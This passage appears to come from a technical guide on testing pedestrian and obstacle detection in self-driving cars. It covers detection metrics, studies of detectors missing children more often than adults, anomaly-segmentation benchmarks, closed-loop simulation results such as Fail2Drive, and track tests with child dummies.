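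The tester first has to decide when the detector's box counts as a detection. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the detector's box and the hand-drawn box share, divided by the total area they cover. An IoU above 0.5 normally counts as a detection.

This rule allows less pixel error in boxes around distant objects. In the 1,920-pixel camera image used earlier, a child 30 centimetres wide is about 8 pixels across at 60 metres and 33 pixels across at 15 metres. Suppose the detector's box is the right size but 3 pixels too far to the left. The IoU is 30/36, or 0.83, for the near child, but only 5/11, or 0.45, for the distant one. The tester would record the distant child as a miss and the box as a false alarm, even though the box is only 11 centimetres out of place. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) similarly argues that scores based on IoU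 undervalue slightly misplaced detections of small objects.

For example, of the ten figures from the first section, the five children scored 0.91, 0.74, 0.55, 0.31 and 0.16 for "pedestrian", and the five gnomes scored 0.62, 0.35, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.04. With a cut-off of 0.50, the detector keeps boxes for three children and one gnome.

| Score | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of the children that the detector finds | 3 of 5, or 60% |
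| Miss rate | Share of the children that it misses | 2 of 5, or 40% |
| Precision | Share of its boxes that really hold a child | 3 of 4, or 75% |

All three change with the cut-off. Average precision combines the results from every cut-off into one number. The tester ranks the figures from highest to lowest score and notes the precision so far at each child. Here the values are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/6 and 5/8, which average 0.81. Benchmarks differ in the details of this calculation. Many also average the result over all categories, such as pedestrians, cars and bicycles, to get mean average precision.

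The tester can also fix the detection rate and count the false alarms. Here, finding four of the five children means accepting two false alarms. This score suits a safety test better than average precision because the tester starts by deciding how many misses are acceptable.

Any of these scores can look good while the detector fails badly on a small group. The invented results below, for a test set of 1,000 pedestrians, show how this can happen.

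| Group | In the test set | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 900 | 873 | 97% |
| Older children | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Toddlers | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The overall recall is 95 per cent, even though the detector missed 15 of the 20 toddlers. A detector that found all 20 toddlers but 15 fewer adults would have the same overall recall. Average precision has the same problem. If a detector never found those 15 toddlers but found everyone else with no false alarms, its average precision would be 0.985. The only remedy is to report results for each group separately, which requires labels that identify the toddlers.

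Those labels are scarce. According to *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026), two widely used collections of pedestrian video, PIE and JAAD, don't label children.

### Eight detectors, 591 children

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) added the missing labels themselves in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*. They have since retitled the paper *Bias Behind the Wheel* and revised its results. The figures here come from the latest version unless stated otherwise.

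The researchers ran eight detectors on 8,311 images from four sets of street scenes. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult, and a third helped settle disagreements. They labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible, because age is hard to judge otherwise. This gave them 19,524 adults and 591 children. A pedestrian counted as detected if the intersection over union (IoU) of the detector's box and the labelled box was above 0.5.

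On average, the detectors missed 43.89 per cent of the children and 23.75 per cent of the adults. The gap is 20.14 percentage points, up from 19.67 in the paper's first version. The paper gives the gap as "20.14% higher", which could be misread as a relative increase. The detectors missed children about 1.85 times as often as adults.

| Detector | Designed for | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap (points) |
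|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Objects in general | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | Objects in general | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 |
| YOLOX | Objects in general | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 |
| RetinaNet | Objects in general | 14.4% | 44.3% | 30.0 |
| MGAN | Pedestrians | 33.6% | 46.5% | 13.0 |
| CSP | Pedestrians | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 |
| ALFNet | Pedestrians | 36.6% | 53.5% | 16.9 |
| PRNet | Pedestrians | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 |

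The detectors designed for pedestrians missed more pedestrians than the general detectors did. On average, they missed 53 per cent of the children and 38 per cent of the adults, compared with 35 per cent and 9 per cent for the general detectors. Their gap between children and adults was smaller because they missed so many adults as well. A tester who chose the detector with the smallest gap would pick CSP, which missed nearly twice as many children as Faster R-CNN.

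Part of the difference between the two groups of detectors may come from the confidence cut-off. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested several of the same designs on other images. When they raised the cut-off from 0 to 0.75, ALFNet's miss rate rose from 7 to 61 per cent, but Cascade R-CNN's rose only from 1 to 11. Li and colleagues give no cut-off when they describe their metric and set-up, so it is hard to know how much of PRNet's 61 per cent miss rate comes from failing to detect children at all and how much from detecting them with low confidence. They also didn't compare false alarms, so Faster R-CNN might have found more children partly by drawing more boxes around things that weren't people.

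The evidence for a gap between children and adults is much stronger than the evidence for the ranking of the detectors. All eight detectors missed children more often than adults, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set. Randomly removing up to 80 per cent of the adults from the data hardly changed the gap.

If anything, the overall gap slightly understates how much more often the detectors miss children than adults. In daylight, they missed 41.25 per cent of the children and 18.80 per cent of the adults, a gap of 22.45 points. At night, they missed 63.20 per cent of the children, and the gap was 25.48 points. The overall gap is smaller than either because about a quarter of the adults appeared in night images, where everyone is harder to detect, compared with only about an eighth of the children. The night result is less certain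 than the daylight one because it depends on about 70 children.

The first version also reported that the detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.52 points more often than light-skinned ones. In the latest version, the two groups differ by 0.44 points, which isn't statistically significant. *No, Waymos aren't racist*, an opinion piece in The Argument, traces this change and suggests that a better image configuration removed the difference. The result for children held up in the same revision, which makes it more credible.

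Li and colleagues suspect that the detectors missed children because children fill smaller boxes, which give a detector less information. Their data fit that explanation, but they didn't compare children and adults of the same height in pixels. Children might also be harder to detect because they crouch and run more, or because the training images contained few of them. The matched pair with a shrunken adult, described in the previous section, could separate the effect of size from these other causes.

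### Earlier and later tests

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) had already reported a similar result. It compared 33 older methods on a set of 589 pedestrians, about 7 per cent of them children. Twenty-seven of the methods missed children more often than adults, including all of the 24 most accurate. Among those 24, the average gap was 7 percentage points, and the miss rate for children was 1.4 times the rate for adults.

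That study is weak evidence about cars. It included only about 40 children, one person did all the labelling, and the pictures showed urban scenes but not driving. Only two of the methods used deep neural networks, as current detectors do. But Brandão also found that the most accurate method missed children almost twice as often as adults, one of the worst ratios in the study, yet still missed fewer children than the next-best method. Li and colleagues later found the same pattern in the general detectors they tested. The miss rate for children matters more to the safety of a child at the kerb than the gap between the rates for children and adults.

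Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors on a far larger set of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. Their labels covered posture and visibility but not age, so the study can't confirm or refute the gap for children, but its results are still relevant to a figure at the kerb. With a cut-off of 0.25, the detectors missed people whose legs were straight and together, which usually means they are standing still, 6.8 points more often than people with legs apart or bent. They also missed people seen from the side 3 points more often than people facing the camera, and someone about to cross is often side-on to the car.

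Hiding part of the body had a larger effect. When an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, the miss rate rose by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 4.7 for an eye, an ear or the nose. A parked car hides the legs first, and it hides much more of a toddler than of an adult. The posture differences remained among people more than 110 pixels tall, so small size doesn't explain them.

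### Waymo's objection

Jie Zhang, one of the researchers behind the child study, argued that the results probably apply to commercial cars (King's College London, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists*, 2023). Manufacturers keep their detection software secret, but Zhang said they usually build it on the same open-source systems. This is an inference, because the researchers had not tested the manufacturers' software.

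Waymo disagreed through its spokesperson Sandy Karp, who said that the company's cars also use lidar and radar, which pick up details that cameras alone would struggle to sense (quoted in GovTech's *Are driverless cars less effective at spotting kids and people of color?*). In 2025, the company still regarded combining cameras, lidar and radar as the safest way to run a robotaxi service at scale, according to Mathews (2025) in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*.

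The objection is a good one when the child is in the car's path, because the car can brake for whatever lidar detects without identifying it. The study's miss rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often a Waymo car would fail to detect a child in front of it.

The objection is less convincing for a child at the kerb, because the car has to identify the figure, and at a distance it relies mostly on its cameras to do that. Waymo (2020) described a similar division when it introduced an earlier set of sensors, writing that lidar helps the car see objects while cameras help it understand its surroundings. If the camera software identifies children less reliably than adults, lidar won't necessarily compensate.

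Lidar could also miss children more often than adults, since a child reflects fewer pulses at the same distance. In 2019, Brandão called for a separate study of lidar, noting that its training data could be biased too. Waymo could show whether its own cars have this problem by publishing miss rates for children and adults at each distance, using all the sensors together. Karp's statement didn't include these figures. The objection also doesn't apply to cars that have only cameras, such as Teslas.

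### Objects the detector has never seen

Children are at least on the detector's list of categories. Garden gnomes usually aren't, and researchers use other test sets for objects like these.

CODA, a dataset released in 2022, contains real driving scenes with objects that are rare or absent in ordinary driving data. Standard detectors trained on such ordinary data found very few of these objects, with a mean average recall (a form of recall averaged over categories) of at most 12.8 per cent.

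Many researchers therefore no longer require the detector to identify a strange object, only to flag it as unfamiliar. They usually start with a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a category such as road, car or person. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) describes the main ways of doing this.

The simplest unfamiliarity score for a pixel is 1 minus its highest category share. In the earlier invented softmax example, the child in a coat had a highest share of 0.98, so the score is 0.02. The gnome and the child in the dinosaur costume both had a highest share of 0.69, so both score 0.31. A cut-off of 0.1 would flag them both, so the planner can treat the costumed child's "background" label as unreliable. But because the two scores are the same, they don't help the car determine which figure might run into the road.

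This method also tends to hide weak evidence because it relies on softmax. Some later methods instead use the raw scores, adjusted to be comparable across categories. Others train the network on street scenes with foreign objects pasted in, so that it learns to assign lower confidence to those objects. Methods that work pixel by pixel tend to flag scattered specks, so newer networks flag whole regions.

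Other methods pass the suspicious regions to a second, much larger model. *OoDDINO* (2025) added such a stage to an existing method and reduced false alarms on small road obstacles from 0.6 to 0.06 per cent of pixels, with the cut-off set to find 95 per cent of the obstacle pixels. Mu and colleagues object that running several large models in sequence takes too long for a moving car. Some methods instead compare parts of the image with text descriptions. One of these, in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), raised a precision-recall score on small lost objects from 46.0 to 69.5.

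### Scores on SegmentMeIfYouCan

SegmentMeIfYouCan, the 2021 benchmark by Chan and colleagues, has become a standard test for these methods. Its anomaly track contains strange objects of many sizes, while its obstacle track focuses on objects lying on the road. The table shows five of the methods that Mu and colleagues compare, including their own, LARAD. "False alarms" means the share of ordinary pixels that a method flags when its cut-off is low enough to catch 95 per cent of the unfamiliar ones.

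| Method | Year | Anomaly track: average precision | Anomaly track: false alarms | Obstacle track: average precision | Obstacle track: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 2022 | 49.1% | 40.8% | 5.0% | 12.7% |
| RbA | 2023 | 90.9% | 11.6% | 91.8% | 0.5% |
| UNO | 2024 | 96.3% | 2.0% | 93.2% | 0.2% |
| PixOOD | 2026 | 68.9% | 54.3% | 88.9% | 0.3% |
| LARAD | 2026 | 96.6% | 2.5% | 90.6% | 0.07% |

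Detectors have improved greatly since 2022. But the scores count pixels, so the last row does not mean that a detector finds nearly every gnome and almost never gives a false alarm.

Suppose the test images contain a mattress that covers 20,000 pixels and four distant gnomes that cover 230 pixels each. A method that flags the whole mattress and none of the gnomes finds 95.6 per cent of the unfamiliar pixels, but only one object in five. Pixel percentages can also be misleading for false alarms. If the scored area of an image is a million pixels, 0.07 per cent of it is 700 pixels, or three patches the size of a one-metre child 60 metres away. Those false alarms would do little harm if they were scattered as single pixels, but could make the car unusable if they formed three such patches in every frame.

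Scores that count whole objects avoid some of this, and they tend to be lower. On the obstacle track, a method called Mask2Anomaly has an average precision of 93.3 per cent by pixel. It scores 69.8 on an object-level measure that combines misses and false alarms, according to *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the object-level measure is closer to what a car needs.

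A method can also do well on one test and badly on another. PixOOD does poorly on the anomaly track but scores 93.6 per cent on a test built from *Lost and Found*, the dataset of small road hazards. LARAD scores only 77.8 per cent on that test. Mu and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on the layout of the scene, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles, such as a gnome in the middle of an empty lane.

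Mu and colleagues relied on layout because earlier methods mostly learned to flag unusual textures, so they could overlook a familiar object in a dangerous place, such as a traffic cone or a rubbish bin in the lane. They made over 6,000 training images by moving objects from the background of street scenes onto the road. Training on these images teaches the network that position matters, which helps with objects in the car's path. It doesn't help much with a figure on the pavement, where both a gnome and a child may look in place.

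### Weighting errors by their effect on driving

The scores so far give the same penalty for missing a toddler in the lane as for missing an adult behind a fence. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles an hour on a dry road with four pedestrians ahead. Detectors A and B each find three of them, with no false alarms. Each pedestrian has an invented weight that represents how much missing them would matter.

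| Pedestrian | Weight | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toddler in the lane, 30 metres ahead | 20 | Missed | Found |
| Child at the kerb, 35 metres ahead | 4 | Found | Found |
| Adult walking away on the pavement, 40 metres ahead | 1 | Found | Found |
| Adult behind a fence, 60 metres ahead | 0 | Found | Missed |

Both detectors have an average precision of 0.75. With detector B, the car can stop in about 26 metres, just short of the toddler. If detector A doesn't find the toddler until the car is 15 metres away, the car travels more than 13 of those metres before the brakes act, and hits the toddler at about 28 miles an hour. If we add up the weights of the pedestrians each detector finds and divide by the total weight of 25, detector A scores 20 per cent and detector B scores 100 per cent.

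Choosing the weights is difficult. Distance is the simplest basis, but a near object may be behind the car. Time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed, is better. The toddler is 2.2 seconds away at this speed. The child at the kerb has no time to collision unless the child moves, so a metric based on time to collision alone would give that child zero weight. Detector B could then miss the child at the kerb as well and still score 100 per cent.

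Volk and colleagues combined several of these ideas in 2020. Their software projects the positions of the car and every object forward for slightly longer than the car needs to brake. If an undetected object would come within a minimum safe distance, the software estimates how severe the impact would be. It then multiplies the detector's score by 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injury, 0.5 for serious injury and 0 for a probable death.

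Researchers increased the speeds in one recorded scene to create a collision course. A detector found five of the nine objects with no false alarms, so its precision was 100 per cent. But one of the four objects it missed was a cyclist on a collision course, so its safety score was 0. Over a larger set of recordings, Faster R-CNN had a higher mean average precision than another detector, YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51), but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48). The difference of 0.02 is too small to mean much, but Faster R-CNN's lead in average precision clearly did not carry over to the safety score.

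More recent metrics extend this approach. *EPSM* (2025) scores the detection of objects and lane markings together, because an error in one can make an error in the other more dangerous. According to the paper, a good score can't guarantee that a vehicle is safe. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* leaves hidden objects out of the score and counts a detection as unsafe if it places an object's nearest surface too far away.

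The metric in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also penalises a box that is farther away than the object or fails to cover it from the car's viewpoint, but not one that is a little too near or too large. Suppose a toddler is 20 metres ahead, and one detector places the toddler at 18 metres and another at 22. A conventional score treats these errors as equal, but the second could lead the car to brake too late.

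In an earlier study, the team also ran detectors in a simulated car and compared each metric with the collision rate. The correlation was 0.925 for its combined metric and 0.699 for mean average precision, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is encouraging, although the collisions were simulated and the team was testing a metric of its own design. The correlation also covers all collisions, so it is weak evidence of how well the metric predicts collisions with toddlers.

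Planner-centred metrics, which Philion and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoid hand-picked weights. The tester runs the planner twice on the same scene, once with the true objects and once with the detected objects, and measures how much the two plans differ. Missing the toddler in the lane counts heavily because the car brakes in the first plan but carries on in the second. Missing the adult behind the fence does not count, since the plans are the same. False alarms are also scored by their effect on the plan.

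The score then depends on the planner as much as on the detector. If the planner never slows for children at the kerb, missing one doesn't change the plan or lower the detector's score. A tester who wants to know whether the detector is good enough should use a planner that responds properly to children, even if the car's own planner doesn't.

### What recordings leave out

Most of these tests score single images, but a car sees the same child many times as it approaches. Suppose a detector misses 44 per cent of children in single images. If its misses in ten successive frames were independent, it would miss a child in all ten only about once in 3,800 encounters. If the misses always came together, it would miss the child in all ten frames in 44 per cent of encounters. The true figure for a car lies somewhere between, and single images can't narrow it down. Recorded video can, if the tester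 notes the distance at which the detector first finds each child.

The child study also covers a limited range of distances, because it labelled only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall. With the camera from the earlier example, a one-metre child is 50 pixels tall at about 33 metres, so this rule would leave out every child of that height who is farther away. On a wet road, a car travelling at 30 miles an hour has to start braking well before it is within 33 metres of the child, so the results would be missing the detections that matter most.

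Hand-drawn labels have gaps as well. If the person labelling an image overlooks a child in deep shadow, the test counts a false alarm against a detector that finds the child and does not penalize one that misses the child.

The biggest limitation is that the detector's output can't change what happens in the recording. Suppose a car recorded its approach to a gnome at a steady 30 miles an hour, and a new detector run on that recording labels the gnome a pedestrian at 40 metres. A car driving with that detector might slow down, get a longer look and correct the label before it had braked hard. In the recording, the car keeps approaching at 30 miles an hour, and the tester counts a false alarm in frame after frame. Recordings can also make a detector look better than it is. A human driver who noticed a child at the kerb may have slowed down during the recording, which gives the detector more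 frames at each distance than it would get in a car that had missed the child.

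## Testing the whole vehicle in simulation and on a track

In a closed-loop test, the driving system's actions change what happens next. The simulator produces sensor data for one moment, and the driving system responds with steering, throttle and brakes. The simulator then calculates where the car would be a fraction of a second later and produces sensor data for that position. A late reaction leaves the car closer to the child, as it would on a road.

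This can reverse a conclusion drawn from recorded images. Suppose a human driver sees a child standing in the lane 40 metres ahead, brakes steadily from 30 miles an hour and stops 5 metres short. A camera taking ten frames a second records 52 frames of the approach. Detector A misses the child until the car is within 20 metres, then finds the child in every frame. Detector B finds the child in every other frame from 40 metres onwards. On the recording, detector A does better, finding the child in 34 frames to detector B's 26, because the slowing car spent most of its time close to the child.

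In a closed-loop test on a dry road, with a reaction time of one second, the car with detector A is travelling at 30 miles an hour when it first detects the child, 20 metres away. It hits the child at about 21 miles an hour. The car with detector B detects the child at 40 metres, its tracker keeps tracking the child through the frames the detector misses, and the car stops 14 metres short.

Small errors can also build up over a drive. A model that brakes slightly late can end up in a situation it never learned to handle. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *BLUE* that tests on recordings hide this build-up. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) found in *RoG-DAgger* that SimLingo, a research model that drives using one camera, often got into near-collisions when it was driving, although its training data contained few of them.

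### Fail2Drive: 100 pairs of routes

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested how well driving models cope with unfamiliar situations in the CARLA simulator. The researchers built 100 pairs of routes, averaging 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains only what standard CARLA offers and the other adds something new. For example, a pedestrian crosses the road in one and an animal in the other. The routes with something new cover 17 kinds of situation.

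The pairs help to distinguish driving skill from memorisation. Geiger, quoted by Landymore in *Mowing Down Simulated Elephants Could Help Self-Driving Cars Prepare For the Chaos*, said that most models are trained and evaluated on the same scenarios, so a strong score may only show that a model has memorised them.

The team ran seven learned models on every route with three random seeds. The table shows how often each model completed a route without a collision or other serious infraction.

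| Model | Input | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
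| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |

The average fall is 22.8 per cent in relative terms and 15 percentage points in absolute terms. A small fall doesn't make a model safe, since Orion had the smallest fall but failed on more than half of the changed routes.

A rule-based program with access to the simulator's own data succeeded on 95.3 per cent of the changed routes, so nearly all of them can be driven, although the team had extended the program to handle these situations.

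### Detecting an obstacle and driving into it

The results varied greatly with what the car had to do. Gerstenecker and colleagues compared the four strongest models (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0) using the harmonic mean of the success rate and the driving score. The driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. This combined score fell by an average of 7 per cent when the car had to slow or stop for something that looked unfamiliar, 34 per cent when it had to steer round an unfamiliar obstacle, and 54 per cent when the situation called for unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

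In the blocked-road tests, trucks, vans or hay bales closed the whole road, and the car had to wait 60 seconds until they disappeared. PlanT 2.0 receives the true position of every object from the simulator, so it can't miss a truck. Its combined score still fell by 69.5 per cent, more than any other model's. TransFuser++'s score fell by only 26.7 per cent, but in one run it correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to continue at full speed.

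Another test blocked the road with a large wall. It used five walls, four of them printed with a picture of a road. All four models went from nearly perfect scores to zero. SimLingo followed the road in the picture and identified a vehicle in it. TransFuser++ also hit the wall, although it has lidar, which measures a flat surface whatever is printed on it. PlanT 2.0 also scored zero, and the picture can't have misled it because it doesn't use images. Five walls are a small sample. Even if they were independent trials, a model that failed at all five could still succeed at up to 45 per cent of similar walls.

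The models seem to have learned to respond to certain familiar cues, not that a car can't drive through solid objects. When the researchers removed the traffic cones from a construction site and left only the large warning sign, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to zero, even though the model still had the obstacle's exact position. This shortcut resembles the one in the star-and-moon experiment, but here it affects planning as well as recognition.

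TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often misjudged which way an oddly parked car was facing, but TransFuser++ sometimes steered around it safely anyway. A test of recognition alone would have counted that misjudgment as an error but missed the error at the blocked road.

Recognition mattered more when animals replaced pedestrians. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to respond correctly to animals with a human-like structure, such as deer and zebras, and often ignored or misclassified pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD tended to draw its bounding box around an animal's legs. If the same pattern holds for small human figures, these models might brake for a standing gnome but miss a crouching child. This is a guess, but a tester could check it in CARLA, which already includes a gnome.

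SimLingo had a collision in 87 per cent of the scenes with people walking in its lane, and its written description often mentioned a car or cyclist that wasn't there. In a separate set of CARLA tests, Ling and colleagues found that generating such descriptions improved SimLingo's driving on 14.5 per cent of routes and made it worse on 23.6 per cent.

Fail2Drive also checks for false alarms, using people standing on the pavement, pictures of a child on a bus stop or advertisement, and objects that the car can pass without leaving its lane. Most models did well, but PlanT 2.0 swerved widely to avoid a mailbox on the centre line. The benchmark treats driving on normally as ideal in all these cases. This is reasonable for a picture of a child, but a car that slows gently for a real child at the kerb has responded correctly.

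### Why these models are not robotaxis

None of the seven models drives a commercial robotaxi. They learned to drive in CARLA or from data recorded there, and CARLA has a small set of objects and situations. In its standard scenarios, pedestrians appear only when they matter to the test, so a model can learn to react whenever it sees one, even though many pedestrians on real streets never step into the road. Waymo's system has more sensors than any of these models and has driven many millions of miles on real roads.

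Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in the real world. It may not even be necessary, because a system trained on real camera images could do badly with CARLA's different graphics and still work well on a street.

Waymo's collisions with chains and gates show that deployed cars can also hit obstacles that people see easily. But we can't tell from these collisions whether Waymo's software has the same weakness as PlanT 2.0. To find out, someone would have to run Waymo's software in closed-loop tests with unfamiliar objects.

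### Later results on the same routes

Models have improved quickly since April 2026. BridgeDrive, a newer model, succeeded on 75.0 per cent of the changed routes without any additions, compared with 61.1 per cent for the best of the original seven. Several teams then raised the scores of existing models further:

- Zhong and colleagues trained SimLingo on situations it had got into through its own driving.
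- Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, added rules that override unsafe commands, including one that brakes for any solid object in the planned path.
- *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that checks each planned path and, if it rejects them all, uses a vision-language model to choose another manoeuvre.
- Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE-Drive*, combined driving models with separate routines for tasks such as passing an obstacle.

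| Driving model | Addition | Success on changed routes before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | Further training | 55% | 66% |
| TFv6 | Safety rules | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| SparseDriveV2 | *AutoAgent0* | 52.7% | 81.0% |
| BridgeDrive | *AutoAgent0* | 75.0% | 85.3% |
| BridgeDrive | *ROSE-Drive* | 75.0% | 94% |

Huang and colleagues used 68 of the 200 routes to revise their system, so the last score isn't a clean test of unfamiliar situations. Before the revision, the system had raised SimLingo's success rate over all 200 routes from 67.2 to 80.0 per cent. Afterwards the rate was 92.0 per cent. On the 132 routes kept out of the revision, the success rate of AutoMoT, another driving model, rose from 68.9 to 94.7 per cent, so the improvement wasn't limited to the routes used for revision. But a new route can still contain a kind of situation that the engineers had studied on another one.

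Experiments in *AutoAgent0* help separate recognition from response. Checking SparseDriveV2's planned paths and braking when none was acceptable cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route. But the success rate over all routes fell from 63.4 to 60.0 per cent, because the car could only brake when its plan was rejected. Better detection of the surroundings raised the rate to 74.0 per cent, and the ability to choose another manoeuvre raised it to 83.4 per cent. When the simulator supplied the true surroundings instead, the rate reached 90.3 per cent. Perfect information helped because the rest of the system could act on it, whereas PlanT 2.0 had similar information and often didn't respond.

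Closed-loop tests of the same system show the trade-off between misses and false alarms. The system gives each planned path a safety score between 0 and 1 and rejects paths that score below a threshold. The researchers tried six thresholds on 34 routes, four of which are shown here.

| Threshold | Collisions per route | Routes that ran out of time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.176 | 4 | 70.6% |
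| 0.43 | 0.059 | 2 | 88.2% |
| 0.60 | 0.029 | 8 | 76.5% |
| 0.84 | 0.000 | 12 | 64.7% |

At the strictest threshold, the car had no collisions, but it failed to finish about a third of the routes. Judged by collision rate alone, this setting would have looked best.

Simulated time can also make a slow system look safer. The car in these tests could produce a new plan every twentieth of a simulated second, but in timed runs each plan took an average of 0.6 seconds to calculate. A real car at 30 miles an hour would travel 8 metres in that time. Tests of a system meant for the road have to include this delay.

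### When a score rewards the wrong response

Even a closed-loop score can rank a car that crashes above one that stops. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) parked two simulated cars on either side of a road and gradually closed the gap between them. When the gap was too narrow to drive through, SimLingo hit a parked car in all 12 runs and received an average driving score of 52.2 out of 100. TFv6 correctly stopped in all 12 runs and averaged 39.1. SimLingo scored higher because its extra progress along the route added more points than the collision penalty removed.

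The researchers therefore recorded separately whether the car tried to pass and whether it passed without contact. They also calculated "decision accuracy", the average of how often the car passed without contact when there was room and how often it stopped when there wasn't. A car that always stops scores 0.5. TFv6 scored highest of the learned models, with 0.60 over several kinds of scene, including left turns across oncoming traffic.

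To score runs with a figure at the kerb, a tester could average the share of child runs in which the car slows enough and the share of gnome runs in which it avoids braking hard. The tester should also report the two shares separately, because the average gives failing to slow enough for a child the same weight as braking hard for a gnome.

### Searching for failures automatically

Testers can also use a program to search for failures. It starts with an ordinary scene, such as a child stepping off the kerb, and changes details such as the child's speed, when the child steps out and the height of the sun. After each run it measures how close the car came to failing, for example by the smallest gap between the car and the child. If a change reduces the gap from 4 metres to 1, the program keeps that change and tries more.

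This approach finds failures much faster than random driving, but the share of runs that fail doesn't measure how often the car would fail on the road. The automatic failure labels can also be wrong. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) reports on 1,000 runs by DriveFuzz, one such search program. DriveFuzz flagged 169 runs, most for crossing a red light or leaving the lane, and only 23 for a collision. When people checked the flagged runs, they found 13 with the wrong combination of labels and marked 19 as uncertain.

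Once a search has found a failure, the tester can look for the conditions where it begins by changing one thing at a time. Bulat and colleagues estimate the point at which a car attempts or completes a manoeuvre in half its runs. Testers could use the same method to find how short a child can be before the car stops reacting. In one set of scenes, Bulat and colleagues keep the geometry fixed and swap in 14 different roadside objects, each intruding half a metre into the car's route. A tester could swap a child for a gnome in the same layout.

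### Generated scenes

A conventional simulator needs a three-dimensional model of every object. Fail2Drive's toolbox includes 17 animals and lets users put any CARLA object on the road. Bulat and colleagues' software accepts a request in plain language, turns it into a plan, builds each scene to within 5 millimetres and measures whether the car has room to pass.

A generative world model learns from recorded driving and produces new sensor data directly, so nobody has to build the object first. Waymo introduced one in 2026 to simulate events that its cars rarely or never encounter. It produces both camera and lidar data, which the cars rely on.

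A tester could ask such a model for a child in a dinosaur costume crouching beside a row of gnomes. But the model's training data may include few such children, and the scene may contain errors that affect the test. The child may change size between frames, or the lidar points may not match the picture. The tester also has to check that the child is in the requested position, because a generated scene doesn't necessarily come with a reliable record of where every object is.

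### Checking that a simulated failure is real

*RefineDrive* (2026) describes software that reads the simulator's records, finds the first collision that was the car's fault, and notes the time, the type of object and its position. The software discards a case if it can't reliably locate the object in the camera image. A tester could apply the same rule to a child hidden behind a parked van.

The tester also has to check that the car could have avoided the failure. Calculating the free width or the stopping distance is more reliable than the common method of having an expert program drive the scene. Bulat and colleagues found that their expert program hit a vending machine at the edge of the lane in every run, even though there was always room to pass, so the common method would have wrongly suggested that the crash was unavoidable.

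Repeating the run shows whether the failure is consistent. Repeats are useful even with the same seed, because Bulat and colleagues found that a fixed seed did not reproduce a run in CARLA. A single collision may therefore be a rare outcome of that scene, and ten repeats would roughly show how often it happens.

If the car still fails, the cause may be the simulated object. The tester can replace the child with a different 3D model of a child, and then with a plain box of the same size. If the car fails with only one of the child models, that suggests a problem with that model's appearance. The tester can also compare the detector's scores on real and simulated versions of the scene.

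The strongest check is to repeat the scene on a track. The tester should repeat some of the scenes that the car passed in simulation, as well as the ones it failed. If the car fails on the track in 8 of 10 scenes that it failed in simulation, and in 3 of 10 that it passed, the simulator is useful for finding problems, but a simulated pass is poor evidence of safety.

### Track tests with child dummies

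A track test uses the real car, sensors, brakes and tyres. A moving platform or a belt usually carries a dummy into the car's path, and the dummy is soft so that a collision does little damage. The best-known tests with child dummies check automatic emergency braking, which is a backup for a human driver.

Euro NCAP uses a child dummy about 1.15 metres tall, the height of a seven-year-old. Before Euro NCAP reorganised its protocols for 2026, the dummy in its main child test ran out from behind parked cars at 5 km/h in front of a car travelling at up to 60 km/h.

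The US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, has a similar test. In the version NHTSA adopted in 2024, the car approaches the dummy at 10 to 50 km/h and must not touch it. The rule was to apply to new light vehicles from September 2029, but a carmakers' trade group challenged it in court in January 2025. Anyone designing a test around either set of speeds should check the version now in force.

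The child in these tests is already running, so the tests don't show whether a car slows for a motionless child at the kerb. The US rule includes checks for false alarms, but they use a steel plate on the road and a gap between two parked cars, neither of which resembles a garden gnome.

### What the dummies leave out

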